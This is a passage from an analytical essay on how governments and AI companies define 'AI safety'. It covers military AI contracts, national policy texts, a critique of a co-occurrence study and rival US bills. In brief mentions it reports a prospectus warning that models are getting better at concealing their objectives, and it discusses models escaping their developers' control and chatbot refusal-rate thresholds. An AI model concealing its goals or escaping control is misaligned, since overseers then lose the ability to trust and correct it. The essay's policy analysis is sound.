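In The Intercept, Khlaaf objects to private companies deciding matters of war that are "ultimately state obligations". Her objection covers both the targets a model recommends and the guardrails that restrain it.

### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses in its terms of service until 2024, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance the following year. By 1 May 2026, both were among seven companies with agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic was left out because of its restrictions.

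OpenAI signed its agreement on 27 February, the day of Trump's order against Anthropic. The company says the signed text rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. These look like Anthropic's two limits plus a third, yet the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's list and blacklisted Anthropic. The Intercept attributes this to the agreement's wording, which it says still allows any use the government considers legal. If so, OpenAI's limits forbid only what the government already considers unlawful. Outsiders can't confirm this because the government blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight".

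| Company | Terms for classified networks | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three limits, by its own account | Amended contract of 27 February, with key passages blacked out |
| Google | Agreement reached, limits unknown | Earlier contract papers only, with no oversight section |
| xAI | Agreement reached, limits unknown | Earlier contract papers only, with no oversight section |
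| Anthropic | Refused to sign without its two limits | Court records, including the emails |

The phrase about "minimal refusal rates" shows that even a released contract may not establish what the two sides agreed to. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the papers it received was marked "draft". A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one, told The Intercept hours later to disregard that, and eventually said it was not the final version. A separate paper, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number. The final contract has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out the text. The papers are good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it remains unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to it.

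Some of OpenAI's assurances concern who may use its models rather than how they may be used. Poulson quotes a company statement of 2 March that Pentagon intelligence agencies "like the NSA" would not use its services. OpenAI had a contract with US Cyber Command at the time. Paul Nakasone, who used to lead Cyber Command and the NSA simultaneously, now sits on OpenAI's board. Such a limit is easy to check if someone publishes the list of customers, but it allows another agency to use the models for the same work.

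Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, doubts OpenAI's and Anthropic's red lines because both companies signed contracts in 2025 to refine models for uses that included "autonomous systems". That term also covers drones that carry blood to field hospitals, so it doesn't by itself prove that the contracts contradict the red lines. Descriptions of the later work might show which kind of system the companies meant, but the government has withheld them.

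### Beyond the contract

A European supplier in Anthropic's position would have no AI regulator to turn to, because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. If it refused such a use, it would have only its contract to rely on, according to Constantin (2026) in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The Act's rules may apply to the program that stops a robotic lawnmower's blade, but not to targeting software made for armies. The laws of war still bind the army that uses the software, but they offer the supplier no certification before the sale. The word "exclusively" means that a foundation model in civilian use is not exempt merely because a defence ministry has bought it too.

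Governments have said a little about shared limits on military AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

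Human involvement is a weaker condition than human control. An officer who has to approve 60 suggested targets an hour takes part in every decision, but has only about a minute per target to notice that a building identified as a barracks is actually a school.

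## How governments write safety into laws and institutions

American national security policy had its own definition of "AI safety" for 19 months. President Biden issued it on 24 October 2024 in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). President Trump rescinded that memorandum on 5 June 2026, and the public text that replaced it does not contain the word "safety".

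### Four official texts

Biden's memorandum defined AI safety as the mechanisms people and organisations use to limit harm from "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior". That describes an activity, whereas engineers use "safety" for a condition in which the remaining risk is tolerable. Under Biden's definition, a developer who worked to limit harm from a model was doing AI safety even if the model remained dangerous.

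The definition covered harm to "individuals and society", which is broad enough to include biased hiring software. It also covered misuse, so the term "AI security" applied only to attacks on AI systems, theft and damage.

Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security set no limit on acceptable risk. In it, he directed the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, to test models that companies volunteered and to send those companies its findings and recommendations, but he gave it no power to stop a release. He also asked several agencies to write a strategy for promoting "internationally shared definitions" within 120 days, a deadline that fell a month after he left office.

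The replacement Trump issued, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI for defence and intelligence to have four qualities. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing when conditions change. A steerable system lets people shape its internal behaviour toward chosen objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. A controllable system lets people monitor and correct it. None of these definitions mentions harm, so a targeting program could have all four qualities and still serve a reckless plan, though the memorandum's opening section does mention minimising harm to civilians.

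Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a turn toward caution by an administration that had placed fairly few restrictions on technology firms. The missing word therefore doesn't show that the administration had stopped worrying.

NIST defined safety more narrowly than Biden did, even though the institute that did his testing was part of NIST. According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk management framework, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. NIST took this definition from an international engineering document, and it closely matches the baseline Fearnley and Habli used to measure concept creep. NIST lists fairness, privacy and security separately from safety among the characteristics of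 a trustworthy system. So in 2024 the biased hiring software was a fairness issue under NIST's framework and a safety issue under the President's memorandum.

NIST leaves thresholds to "human judgment" and advises organisations to settle conflicts between its framework's criteria according to the values at stake. It is now revising the framework, but the definition of "safe" could stay the same because it mentions none of the subjects the Trump administration told NIST to remove.

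The scope of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, has already changed once. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Lin and colleagues described it that year as one of the influential reports that use "safety" for the full range of risks from advanced AI. The 2026 edition leaves those subjects out and concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel. It still covers job losses and the weakening of people's autonomy, which makes the boundary a little odd.

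The report sets no threshold and recommends no policy. Its forewords also show how differently governments can use the phrase "AI safety". India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety for poorer countries to inclusion and institutional readiness, and says they also need fair access to computing power. On that view, a farmer's lack of access to AI would count as a safety problem, although safety engineers would not usually call it a hazard.

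The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. OpenAI's catastrophic-risk policy uses nearly the same figures.

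Those figures measure severity, but the law describes likelihood only in words. A developer that puts the yearly chance of such a disaster at one in 10,000 must decide for itself whether that is "material". An analysis by the California State Assembly calls the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than one the governor vetoed in 2024. Developers have to publish how they manage the risk, but the state doesn't approve their models. SB 53 doesn't cover the hiring software or a chatbot that contributes to one teenager's suicide. California dealt with the chatbot problem in a separate law.

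| Text | Harms | Who judges | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum, 2024 (rescinded) | Any harm to individuals or society, including from misuse | Developers, with advice from government testers | None |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Danger to life, health, property or the environment | Organisations that build or use AI | None |
| International report, 2026 | Misuse, malfunctions and social disruption at the frontier | Each government | None |
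| California's SB 53, 2025 | Disasters involving the most advanced models | Developers, who must publish their methods | 50 casualties or $1 billion, with no stated probability |

### Whether a new name changes the work

Several public bodies have removed "safety" from their names since 2024. If the word guides what officials do, their work should have changed too.

The titles of the international AI summits are a poor test of whether safety stayed on the agenda. The Bletchley meeting of November 2023 was called the AI Safety Summit. Its successors were the AI Seoul Summit (May 2024), the AI Action Summit in Paris (February 2025) and the AI Impact Summit in India (February 2026). The title no longer included "safety" from Seoul onward, while Biden was still US president, but leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, promising to publish policies on severe risks.

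At the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that worrying about safety would not win the future. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration.

Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He also announced a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. That would have been hard to arrange in three days, so the renaming may not have been just a response to Vance, though the timing suggests one. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle (2025) gave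 the same reasons in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee.

The press release seems inconsistent. In it, Kyle says that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, says that it had focused on security "from the start". But the release also says the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although it had earlier treated discrimination as a safety matter. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the new remit a significant departure from the institute's 2023 remit, which was to explore all the risks.

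On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The new center would test for "demonstrable risks" and look for foreign influence through rival countries' AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

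| Institute | What it was told to examine before | What it was told to examine after |
|---|---|---|
| British | All risks, including discrimination and effects on democracy | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with no focus on bias or free speech |
| American | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous behaviour, and risks to civil rights and privacy | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign influence |

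These are instructions from politicians, and an institute may spend its time differently. Lutnick's list omits autonomous behaviour, but he introduced the list with "such as", so the omission doesn't prove that CAISI stopped testing for it.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. The instructions partly support both views. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact with the government for testing, which is almost exactly the job Biden had given the old institute. CAISI also kept the weapons and cyber tests, but not the work on civil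 rights.

The American institute's priorities changed before its name did. Early in 2025, NIST sent the institute's outside scientists guidance that dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness", months before Lutnick renamed the institute. The British government changed its institute's name and priorities on the same day. Neither case shows what a new name does by itself, because both institutes changed more than their names.

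The British institute's new name also describes its work poorly. In a statement of 24 February 2025, a minister warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and called the institute critical to dealing with them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Engineers call a model escaping control without anyone's help a failure of safety, not security. The institute has since funded research on protecting social systems from AI, with grants of up to £200,000. It also helps run the secretariat of the international report, which still has "Safety" in its title.

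### One word in Chinese

A Chinese ministry could not have made Kyle's change so easily, because the word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. It appears in the Chinese terms for seat belt, emergency exit, cybersecurity and national security. Translators have to choose one English word each time, and English readers may wrongly assume that the Chinese writer made the same choice.

China's official standards apply the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", to a wide range of risks. In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued TC260-003, a technical document usually translated as "Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service". It lists 31 *anquan* risks in five groups. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the socialist system and material that damages the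 country's image. The second is discrimination. The others are commercial wrongs, such as stealing trade secrets; violations of people's rights, including harm to their physical or mental health; and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

A chatbot that criticises the Communist Party can therefore fail on *anquan* even if it hurts nobody. Few Western writers on AI safety would count such criticism as a hazard, and many would call censoring it a harm. But the Chinese list also includes discrimination, while the British government has told its institute not to focus on bias.

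Unlike the four texts above, the Chinese document sets pass marks for tests. When assessors test a chatbot, it must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The second limit prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing everything. Both figures measure obedience to a list of forbidden subjects rather than the chance that somebody comes to harm, so neither is a risk threshold in the engineers' sense.

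### Counting a word's neighbours

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure how far official meanings of safety differ. They collected policy texts from the EU, the United States and China, covering 2023 to 2025. To find which terms appeared near "safety" or *anquan*, they used a program that moved a 15-term window along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together.

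Two common words will often share a window by chance. Guo and Zhang therefore used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares the actual overlap with the overlap that chance would produce. If P(*x*) is the share of windows that contain the word *x*, and P(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*, then

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [P(*x*, *y*) ÷ (P(*x*) × P(*y*))]

NPMI(*x*, *y*) = PMI(*x*, *y*) ÷ [−log₂ P(*x*, *y*)]

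Suppose a text has 1,024 windows. "Safety" appears in 128 of them, "health" in 64, and both in 32. The two words would appear together in 8 windows by chance, so they appear together four times as often as expected, and the PMI is log₂ 4 = 2. Dividing this by −log₂ (32/1,024) = 5 gives an NPMI of 0.4. An NPMI of 1 means that neither word ever appears without the other, 0 means that they appear together as often as chance predicts, and −1 means that they never appear together.

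The closest neighbour was different in each set of texts:

| Texts | Closest neighbour | NPMI | Windows with the neighbour | Share of those with "safety" or *anquan* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 0.517 | 975 | 73% |
| US | robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 93% |
| China | stability | 0.242 | 135 | 95% |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China govern different things under the name "AI safety". In their reading, the EU certifies AI as a product that must not injure people, the United States tunes it as a system that must work well, and China manages it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that technical adjustments cannot reconcile the three approaches.

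The American figure is far too weak to support this. Because the window advances one term at a time, a word that appears once turns up in 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15, so the result almost certainly depends on a single use of the word. The same is true of "reliability", the second-closest neighbour. Without those two uses, the closest neighbours would have been "risk mitigation" and "auditor", both at 0.225, and the result would have suggested that the United States associates safety more with inspection than with engineering.

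The American texts also include Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The best support for Guo and Zhang's view of the United States is Trump's 2026 memorandum, which they could not have used. In it, Trump asks for reliability and robustness by name but leaves out safety altogether.

Their scores can't be compared across the three sets of texts, either. The Chinese term for "rights" or "interests" appears in 75 windows, all of which also contain *anquan*, yet the pair scores only 0.225 because *anquan* is so common. The published scores imply that it appears in about 37% of the Chinese windows, while "safety" appears in about 22% of the European windows and 14% of the American ones. NPMI measures how far two words' appearances together exceed chance, and a common word often appears beside other words by chance. China's 0.242 therefore doesn't mean that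 stability is less closely tied to *anquan* than health is to "safety" in Europe. By the simple share in the last column, the Chinese tie is the closest of the three.

The European result is more reliable because "health" appears 83 times. But the AI Act repeatedly uses the stock phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", which would produce a high score whatever "safety" means there, even though people usually list things side by side because they consider them different.

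Another of Guo and Zhang's measures, degree centrality (the share of other terms a word is linked to), fits their account badly. They expected Europe's texts to be organised around law and rights, and America's around markets and risk. But "right" scored higher in the American texts (0.367) than in the European ones (0.306).

### Different lists or different things

Even perfect scores would not show that governments mean different things by safety, because the words used near a term don't determine what it refers to. A cardiologist's notes use "heart" near "valve" and an insurer's use it near "premium", but both refer to the same organ. To show a difference in meaning, one has to look at which cases each government would call unsafe.

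China, the United States and the EU agree on some cases. All three signed the Bletchley Declaration, which states that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, including misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity risks. China and the EU both nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the report does not list the United States among the nominating governments. Chinese and American companies contributed to the Singapore research agenda. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes that agenda in its references, along with a risk framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a set of tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, so Chinese institutions also use the English word "safety" for dangers from the most advanced models.

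Guo and Zhang accept that officials can read one another's texts and agree on words, but they reasonably expect trouble when each government has to carry out what it signed. Joint testing is therefore better evidence than a declaration, because the testers have to agree on what counts as a failure. The American and British institutes did this in late 2024, when they tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI together before and after both governments had published similar lists of dangers. That was an easy case, and a joint test by American and Chinese institutes would be much better evidence of whether the difference is as deep as Guo and Zhang believe.

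The official texts so far list dangers that partly overlap. If a chatbot explains how to make a pathogen more infectious, officials in Beijing, Brussels and Washington would all call it dangerous, and a laboratory in any of those cities could use the others' test results. If it ranks job applicants by ethnicity, it breaks China's *anquan* rules and raises a question of rights in Europe, but the American center is no longer instructed to check for this. If it criticises the Communist Party, only the Chinese assessor would mark it down. Guo and Zhang are right that a certificate from one government cannot replace another's, but testers could still exchange results on individual dangers.

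## Whether the meaning follows the speaker's interests

People who disagree about AI safety often accuse one another of defining it to suit themselves. The hypothesis behind this accusation is that speakers choose the meaning that burdens them least or benefits them most. If so, a manufacturer whose heaters never catch fire but often tip over would define a safe heater as one that doesn't catch fire.

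If the meaning follows the speaker's interests, an AI company's definition of safety should leave out dangers that come from its main source of revenue. The definition should also differ between audiences, such as investors and voters, and change when the company's situation changes, for example when it takes on shareholders.

Almost any statement benefits its speaker in some way, since even a stand that loses money may impress future employees. If critics can count any benefit they find afterwards, no evidence can contradict the hypothesis that the meaning of "AI safety" follows the speaker's interests. A fairer test counts only the gains a speaker could reasonably expect at the time, such as money, contracts, votes or protection from lawsuits.

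### Two bills

In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a very different proposal, a confidential draft that Politico published on 16 October.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control.

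*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban its development. It would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of AI had set rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also ban "precursor" traits, meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six listed is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to the libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

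| Question | Anthropic's draft | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | A disaster from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model | Superintelligence, and any trait that could lead to it |
| How likely must it be? | Foreseeable and imminent | Possible |
| Who judges? | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | A new cabinet department with expert advisers |
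| Who pays? | Developers may pay their own evaluators | Developers stop work, and violators face up to 20 years in prison |

The sponsors' summary gives no source for the new department's budget, which would presumably come from taxpayers.

Both proposals address catastrophe, including loss of control of a model. They differ most over how likely a catastrophe must be before the law applies. If a model halved the time its developer needs for research and showed no sign of escaping, the government could not block it under Anthropic's draft, because no disaster would be imminent. The other bill would probably make it illegal even to possess the model. That bill's sponsors said in September that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw products already in use.

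Automated research is also central to Anthropic's business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's application to sell shares, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's plan and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Critics condemned that pursuit in November in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The two definitions of danger therefore differ on the capability Anthropic would find hardest to give up, which matches the first prediction.

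Anthropic's draft bill does address AI self-improvement. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) is otherwise hostile to the draft, but credits it with useful provisions on automated AI research and on models that escape containment. Anthropic's text aims to manage self-improvement, whereas Sanders and Casar's would forbid it. This difference doesn't show that Anthropic was acting out of self-interest, because a company that sincerely thought it could manage the risk would write the same thing.

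Politicians have interests too. Sanders campaigns against "AI oligarchs" and would lose no revenue from a ban. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" to ban only self-improving AI, and thought it might attract Republicans. He had narrowed the danger he proposed to ban as he looked for votes, though legislators ordinarily narrow bills to get them passed.

A better comparison for Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026 that also deals with catastrophic risk, requires outside evaluators and overrides many state laws on frontier AI. Hashim finds Anthropic's version weaker in two main ways. First, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". Second, to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court. The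 court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm to the developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. The court would presumably consider that harm when deciding whether the risk was large and imminent enough, but it would then have to weigh the developer's losses separately.

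Hashim sees business interests prevailing over safety. He also suggests, as does Mowshowitz, that a company the Pentagon had just blacklisted feared officials would use safety powers to punish it. That fear would explain the court and the clause barring every other agency from suspending a model, but not the unlicensed evaluators, who would make things easier for a developer under any administration.

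Self-interest is therefore easier to see in the draft's choice of judge than in its list of harms. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion follow California's law, and Anthropic could accept a fairly frightening list of dangers as long as the judge suited its interests.

### Investors, voters and the tax office

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, about 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company warns that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

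A month later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote for the public in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as the prospectus does, but argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. The two documents list nearly the same harms, but the prospectus presents catastrophe to investors as a cost to the company, while Amodei presents it to the public as a reason to want careful developers. Anthropic presents itself as one of those developers.

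Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger and is meant to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it says little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law explains much of this focus on investors, because a prospectus exists to tell buyers of shares what could lose them money, and a company that leaves out a serious risk can expect lawsuits. Even a sincere company would therefore write differently for investors than for voters.

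OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the description of its mission in its yearly tax return. Its *Form 990* (2025), signed in November of that year, gives the mission only as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The American tax authority can use a non-profit's description of its mission to judge whether it still deserves its tax exemption, as Willison (2026) explains. Fortune (2026) links the deletion to the company's restructuring, which gave investors a direct share of its profits.

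The timing fits the third prediction, and OpenAI removed the word from a document where it had some legal force. But the new sentence closely follows OpenAI's 2018 charter, so it was not invented for the investors. OpenAI also later published its rules on safety cases for training, which commit it to more than the deleted word did.

Anthropic's record on state law is harder to interpret. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53, it said that it would prefer federal rules to a "patchwork" of state ones but that AI progress would not wait for Washington. Its 2026 draft, which would have overridden SB 53, fits that earlier preference, though it looks like a reversal. But Anthropic had not announced that the Commerce Department could never tighten the federal law. Hashim notes that under the draft, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

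Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text translated the company's policy ideas for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. On 7 December Amodei admitted mistakes and said he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

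Amodei also said that Anthropic had pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in five other states and had helped Illinois pass the strongest in the country, as reported in 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Hashim lists an Illinois law among those the draft would have cancelled. A company pursuing a single interest would be unlikely to campaign for a law and then circulate a draft that would cancel it, unless it wanted to use the state law as a bargaining chip. Poor coordination seems a more likely explanation.

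### Accusations from every side

Most accusations about how people use the word "safety" concern their motives, but a bad motive doesn't make a definition wrong. A heater manufacturer may profit from a strict fire test and still be right that heaters should pass one.

One accusation is regulatory capture, in which a company uses regulation to shut out competitors. After Amodei's December post, the X user Alexey Fateev wrote that everything Amodei did was meant to win Anthropic more power and control over who can develop AI. Others said he wanted to crush open models that compete with Claude (华尔街见闻 reports both complaints). The investors and executives of the "Tech Right" make a similar charge against large AI companies in general.

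The mechanism is real, because a fixed cost takes a smaller share of a large firm's revenue. A $20 million audit would cost Anthropic about 0.1% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz gives for its third quarter, but it would cost a rival with revenue of $50 million 40%.

Amodei's account of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, can serve as a reply to the capture charge. He says that all the big companies hated the bill, although they should have welcomed it if they expected such rules to protect them. He has a stake in the question, however. The capture charge is also hard to reconcile with Hashim's, since one critic thinks Anthropic wants rules that are too strict and Hashim thinks it wants rules that are too weak. Both could be right about a rule that cost Anthropic little and ruined everyone else, but letting evaluators certify themselves would cost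 its rivals little too.

Other critics say that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm. Brent Mittelstadt's complaint about the narrow agenda of the 2023 summit suggests this view. The charge about interests is that companies like discussing future disasters because rules about those disasters don't burden them today. That may be true of a vague pledge, but not of an immediate pause on advanced AI. Anthropic's draft also leaves state child-safety and civil-rights laws in place, so it would not have removed protection from those harms in exchange for protection from catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the reverse accusation, guessing that bias researchers wanted to thwart work on extinction.

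The charge of censorship comes mainly from the Trump administration, whose commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used it to justify renaming the American institute. The charge applies to some extent to content filters and much more to China's rules on political content. It applies little to tests for biological weapons, which the administration kept. The administration's own campaign against "ideological bias" also concerns what models say.

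Supporters of regulation say their opponents ridicule safety to avoid rules. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar complains that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Amodei writes of an "anti-regulation coalition" that Anthropic has spent money to oppose. Pete Hegseth's heading about "Utopian Idealism" is certainly ridicule, and it introduced a policy that removed limits on the Pentagon's use of AI.

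But some people reject a safety bill because of what is in it. Reason complains that Sanders and Casar's bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, still wants one and would consider a pause lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Since he is asking for a regulator, his opposition can't be an attempt to avoid rules.

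### Definitions that cost their holders money

The best evidence against the view that a speaker's interests alone determine what "AI safety" means is Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to drop its two limits on military use. Hegseth had already named the penalty, so the company could foresee the loss. Nolan reports that the company warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and of customers delaying or abandoning purchases.

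The stand may have appealed to some customers and recruits, but publicity probably wasn't the motive, since companies don't normally risk a government blacklisting to get it.

In the same month, though, Anthropic gave up its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports this change alongside the Pentagon's threats. A connection is doubtful, because the promise restricted how Anthropic trained its models, and dropping it did nothing to meet the Pentagon's objection to limits on how the military could use them. Competition with other developers is a better explanation. So Anthropic kept a commitment that was losing it government work and abandoned one that could have put it behind its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, similarly describes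 a company that sometimes does admirable things at substantial cost and at other times is "deeply disappointing".

Many speakers have no AI revenue to protect, yet their definitions still differ. Fearnley and Habli took their baseline from their profession, and the European Commission took its concern with poor sleep partly from the regulation it was explaining. Norbert Wiener gave his warning in 1960, before any company sold chatbots. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so the company's revenue can't have been the original source of his concern.

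An organization's interests can also shape its definition of AI safety without changing anyone's mind. An AI company will tend to hire researchers who believe that careful development can make powerful models safe, and people who think nobody should build such models will tend not to apply. The company's definition will then suit its business even if every employee is sincere. One company's documents aren't enough to distinguish this selection from deliberate choice. A study could do so by following researchers as they moved between universities, companies and government, and recording whether their definitions changed.

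### What the public hears

The hypothesis also assumes that listeners understand the term in a way that serves the speaker. A company gains by calling its product safe only if customers hear a promise they care about, and a politician gains by attacking "AI safety" only if voters dislike what they think it means.

There seems to be no good study of what the public takes "AI safety" to mean. Annenberg and Politico polled people about regulation and risk instead. Someone could tell Politico that AI might destroy humanity and still think "AI safety" means keeping children away from bad chatbots.

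A useful survey would first ask people to define "AI safety" in their own words, before any question mentions extinction, children or bias. It could then describe cases such as a biased loan decision, a stolen model and a chatbot that encourages self-harm, and ask whether a company that had called its AI safe would be breaking its word by allowing each one. Replacing "AI safety" with "AI security" or "responsible AI" for half the sample would show how much the label affects the answers.

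The states' suits against OpenAI may produce the first decent evidence, because parties in American advertising cases often commission surveys on what consumers took a claim to mean.

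## Why no single definition has held

People with nothing to sell also disagree about what "AI safety" means, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation. Philosophers and sociologists have other explanations, which are easiest to compare using one example. Suppose a developer licenses the same foundation model to a start-up, a bank and an army. The start-up builds a companion app for teenagers on it, the bank uses it to answer customers' questions, and the army uses it to rank possible targets.

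### One model, three jobs

Each customer has to answer the five questions behind any claim of safety:

| Question | Companion app | Bank's customer service | Ranking of military targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe for whom? | Teenagers, including any who are already unwell | Customers and the bank | The army's own troops, and civilians near a target |
| From what harm? | Suicide, self-harm, sexual content, dependence | Leaked data, wrong advice, embarrassment | Attacks on the wrong people, failure in combat |
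| In what use? | Private conversations over months, some with children who lie about their age | Short questions about cards, loans and payments | Lists that an officer checks before an attack |
| At what level of risk? | Minimal and "acceptable", with no number | Whatever losses the bank and its regulators accept | Civilian harm that is not excessive for the military advantage |
| On whose judgement? | The seller, then regulators and courts | The bank, then its regulators | Commanders and their lawyers |

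The enemy soldiers on the army's list are missing from the first row, because the army wants the system to help kill them.

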